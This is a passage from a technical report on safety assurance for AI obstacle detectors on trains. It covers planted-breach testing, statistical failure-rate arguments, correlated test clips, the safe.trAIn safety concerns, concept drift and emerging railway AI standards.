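The request for the unapproved task should come through the usual channel from someone who could plausibly make it. Staff shouldn't face discipline if they grant it, since the exercise tests the procedure. The exercise can show, for example, that the person who manages access has never seen the list of permitted tasks.

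The human test should measure the slowest responses as well as the average. If most drivers respond in 4 seconds but one takes 15, the train covers 250 metres at 60 km/h before that driver acts. Drivers who know an exercise is coming will respond faster than usual. The operator should also time the people who handle slower breaches, such as the control-room supervisor on a night shift.

### How many breaches to plant

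If the whole chain detects every one of 300 planted breaches, the $3/n$ rule used earlier for obstacles supports an upper limit of 1 per cent on its miss rate, provided that the breaches are independent and representative. One miss raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

For a hazard that can occur at any time, the corresponding calculation uses hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

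$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper end of the SIL 4 range, therefore takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. The fleet of 40 trains would need more than 2,000 years to accumulate them. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give the same figure for SIL 4 and 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1. They conclude that that many hours are too hard to accumulate, so assessors have to analyse the model itself.

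Separate safeguards can make the task manageable. Consider a driverless train that runs into fog once every ten hours, with an obstacle on the track in one of every 1,000 such cases. Assume that its detector finds nothing in fog, but that the train always slows down safely if either its own monitor or a trackside sensor reports the fog. If each of these misses one case in 100, independently of the other, the rate of unprotected encounters is

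$$0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-8}\ \text{per hour}$$

Each safeguard needs about 300 trials without a miss. Without the trackside sensor, the train's monitor would have to miss no more than one case in 10,000, and showing that would take about 30,000 trials. The smaller number of trials is enough only if the two safeguards fail independently. If thin mist causes both safeguards to miss in one case in 200, the rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 50 times the target. The operator also needs evidence of how often fog and obstacles occur, which it can collect from ordinary service.

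### Why 300 tests may be worth only ten

Clips cut from the same recording are not independent trials, because they share the same fog, light and camera. Suppose a tester cuts 300 clips from recordings of ten foggy mornings and the detector misses none. If each morning counts as only one trial, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 26 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent trials would give.

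Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why software failures often cluster. Conditions may stay for a while in a range that the software handles badly, or one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. In some of their calculations, a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few, possibly because an unbroken run of successes may mean only that the tests were nearly identical. A tester can make the tests less alike by using fewer clips from each morning and recording on more mornings, on different trains.

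Planted breaches also tend to be more obvious than real ones. Testers can easily arrange dense fog or unplug a cable, but the most common breach in service may be light mist that puts visibility just below the limit. Suppose a monitor catches every obvious breach but misses 20 per cent of those in light mist. If light mist accounts for 10 per cent of planted breaches and 70 per cent of real ones, the monitor will miss 2 per cent of breaches in the test and 14 per cent in service.

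Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that testing an automated car in every scenario on a list doesn't give the remaining risk unless the tester also knows how often each scenario occurs. They add that the number of faults found doesn't measure this risk either, citing a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing many such faults would barely improve safety.

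A railway needs two sets of tests. Difficult breaches chosen by engineers are good for finding weaknesses, while a random sample of breaches from service, weighted by how often each kind occurs, is better for estimating the miss rate. A single percentage that combines both sets of results is useless for either purpose.

### The safe.trAIn safety argument

Passing many tests does not establish that people labelled the training pictures correctly or that simulated fog resembles real fog. The safe.trAIn project organised its argument for a driverless regional train around such questions. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) lists 22 *AI safety concerns*, which are underlying problems specific to AI that could make a system less safe. The project adapted the list from *AI Hazard Management* (2023).

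Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, show how to turn a concern into something an assessor can check. A team first divides it into specific goals, then writes *verifiable requirements* that have a yes-or-no answer, and finally chooses a measurement or review for each. Their example is a model that marks the track in a picture. One concern is that artificial training pictures may differ from real ones. If $P$ is the model's score on a set of pictures and $\varepsilon$ is the agreed tolerance, one requirement is

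$$|P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{artificial}}| \le \varepsilon$$

A model that scores 90 on one set of pictures and 93 on the other passes if the tolerance is 5. The model could score the same on both sets and still process them differently, so another requirement is to compare its internal values on the two sets. A team of AI, safety and railway experts has to choose the tolerances. A generous tolerance can let a weak result pass, so the assessor should ask why the team chose it.

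Some requirements need no measurement. For example, annotators have to pass a test on the labelling rules, because one annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. The team also excluded deliberate attacks on the pictures from the requirements. Such attacks were rated very unlikely in the project's risk analysis, and a railway that disagrees would have to add a requirement to cover them.

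The table groups all 22 concerns by the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer propose.

| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Checks of the data | Discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate splitting |
| Reviews, documents and established engineering practice | ODD specification; performance requirements; development documentation; transparency; data sources; understanding of the data; model design; integration |
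| Tests on the hardware or in the field | Hardware issues; operational data issues |
| Mitigation not shown | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| Declared irrelevant | Concept drift |

Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for 17 of the concerns. Naming methods is weaker than showing that a finished train meets 17 sets of requirements, and much of the evidence consists of reviews and documents. Schnitzer and colleagues also state that addressing every concern wouldn't give an estimate of the probability of harm. The argument and the statistical tests therefore complement each other.

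### The four gaps

The project team couldn't show that it had closed the gap between synthetic and real data. Methods for measuring the gap exist, and the team had a theoretical argument, but Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that demonstrated a sufficient solution. The gap also affects tests of the monitor, because testers often have to simulate rare weather.

Developers need a way to find corner cases, which are rare and difficult situations within the ODD, and then show that the model handles them well. They will miss some, so the train also needs reliable out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in service. The project had PROWL, the monitor for unknown objects described earlier, but good scores on painted-in objects don't establish that it is reliable on a working railway.

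The project didn't address uncertainty. To do so, it would have to account for several sources of uncertainty, such as noisy measurements and the model's lack of knowledge, and provide a reliable runtime monitor. Data drift requires a monitor that automatically detects both significant drops in performance and significant changes in operating conditions in real time. Methods for both tasks exist, but the team hadn't applied them to its train.

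The largest gap in the safe.trAIn argument is in detecting use beyond the tested conditions, because corner cases, uncertainty and data drift all require monitoring in service. To fill this gap, an operator would have to test the monitor on its own line, with enough independent breaches of those conditions to support the rate assumed in its safety case. Citing the other 17 concerns would not be a substitute for this test.

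### Do obstacles stay the same?

Zeller and Schnitzer set concept drift aside because they assume that obstacles won't change significantly. They write that a human "will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train", which is true of human bodies but too narrow a reason to ignore concept drift.

*Concept drift* is a change in the relationship between an input and its correct answer. For example, if the operator buys a wider train, a person standing close to the track who was safe beside the old train may be in the path of the new one. The correct answer for the same picture then changes from "clear" to "obstacle". A rule that drivers must also receive alerts about people approaching the track would change the correct answers too, as would using the detector to plan bush cutting. New workwear mainly causes data drift because it changes the pictures.

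The assumption could hold if the train, the task and the definition of an obstacle stay fixed, and the safety case should then state these conditions as limits. The project's own development process is more cautious, because Zeller and colleagues include detecting concept drift in their plan for monitoring trains in service. A camera cannot detect that the definition of an obstacle has changed, so the procedure for changing equipment and rules should include a check for this.

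### Can such evidence support approval?

The most optimistic view comes from Gleirscher and colleagues, whose design for driverless freight trains uses three pairs of a neural network and a conventional program. Their target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour at speeds up to 120 km/h, and they assume that each method misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the errors are independent, a pair misses 0.04² = 0.16 per cent. With three such pairs and an obstacle or degraded picture twice a day, the rate is

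$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that when fog or snow blinds all the cameras, at least one channel in a pair would recognise the problem and stop the train. To stay within the target, all three pairs could miss the same obstacle in only about one encounter in 830,000. If bad weather blinds the cameras in one encounter in 100, the monitor that recognises bad weather may fail in only about one in 8,300 of those encounters. The low hazard rate depends on this monitor, but showing that it is reliable enough would take some 25,000 independent tests without a miss, which nobody has done.

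The target depends on the function and the possible harm. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) uses limits of 10⁻⁷ for an accident with one death and 10⁻⁹ for one with several. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report safety integrity objectives from SIL 1 to SIL 3 for selected driving functions. They expect a single trained component to reach only a low level of integrity, so the rest of the system has to make up the shortfall, for example through dissimilar detectors and checks against maps.

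Using a human driver as the benchmark may be no easier, because the figures for drivers conflict. Thomas and Conrad mention a simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours, and a study in which drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility. The second figure isn't a detection rate, because a driver may see an obstacle too late to stop. But it suggests that a long-range detector could be safer than a driver even if it missed more obstacles at close range.

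Braband and Schäbe take a middle position. They would treat a trained model as a statistical component and give it part of the permitted failure rate, provided the supplier discloses the model to the assessor and the data are representative. The general functional-safety standard advises against AI at SIL 2 and above, but they read this as being about AI that corrects faults in a control system, not AI that performs the control function. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes reducing the testing by including earlier evidence in a cautious calculation, but concludes that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

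Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are more sceptical, and Hunter reports that the European railway standards offer no concrete route for trained models in autonomous train control. The evidence supports the sceptics on driverless trains, because the favourable calculations rely on independence and weather detection that nobody has demonstrated at the required level. The evidence is more encouraging for an advisory detector like the one on the branch line, where a few hundred well-chosen tests can support a 1 per cent limit, provided the driver keeps watching.

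### What new standards would add

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, but not against design errors or imperfect training. They therefore turn to UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for such errors. Braband and Schäbe note that a draft of UL 4600 explained what a safety case should argue but not how, and stated that conformance did not guarantee a safe vehicle. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) replaces the 2018 edition, so a supplier that relies on redundancy has to check the rule in the new text.

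A planned amendment to EN 50716, the railway software standard, would add guidance on AI without changing the core technical requirements. According to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), the draft entered public enquiry in April 2026 and is listed for publication in April 2027. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes guidance on AI in areas that aren't safety-critical and in software development tools. That could help with an office assistant or a planning program, but not with approving a driverless train's obstacle detector.

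ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is closer to what an assessor needs. BSI says this series, TS 22440, covers AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect against AI errors. The comment period for the part with worked examples closed in April 2026. Until the series is complete, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend the existing ISO/IEC TR 5469, which calls for protective system designs and runtime monitoring.

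CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on exceptional measures to have standards for the EU AI Act available by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Like the Act's requirements, these standards will apply to railway safety equipment only through railway law. Thomas and Conrad mention a more specific German project, DIN SPEC 91516, which is meant to describe human driving performance as a basis for specifying AI on trains. It could set the human benchmark that a detector has to match.

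Until a railway standard sets pass marks for monitors, the operator and the assessor have to agree on them. They should do so before the tests begin, while nobody knows which marks the system would pass.
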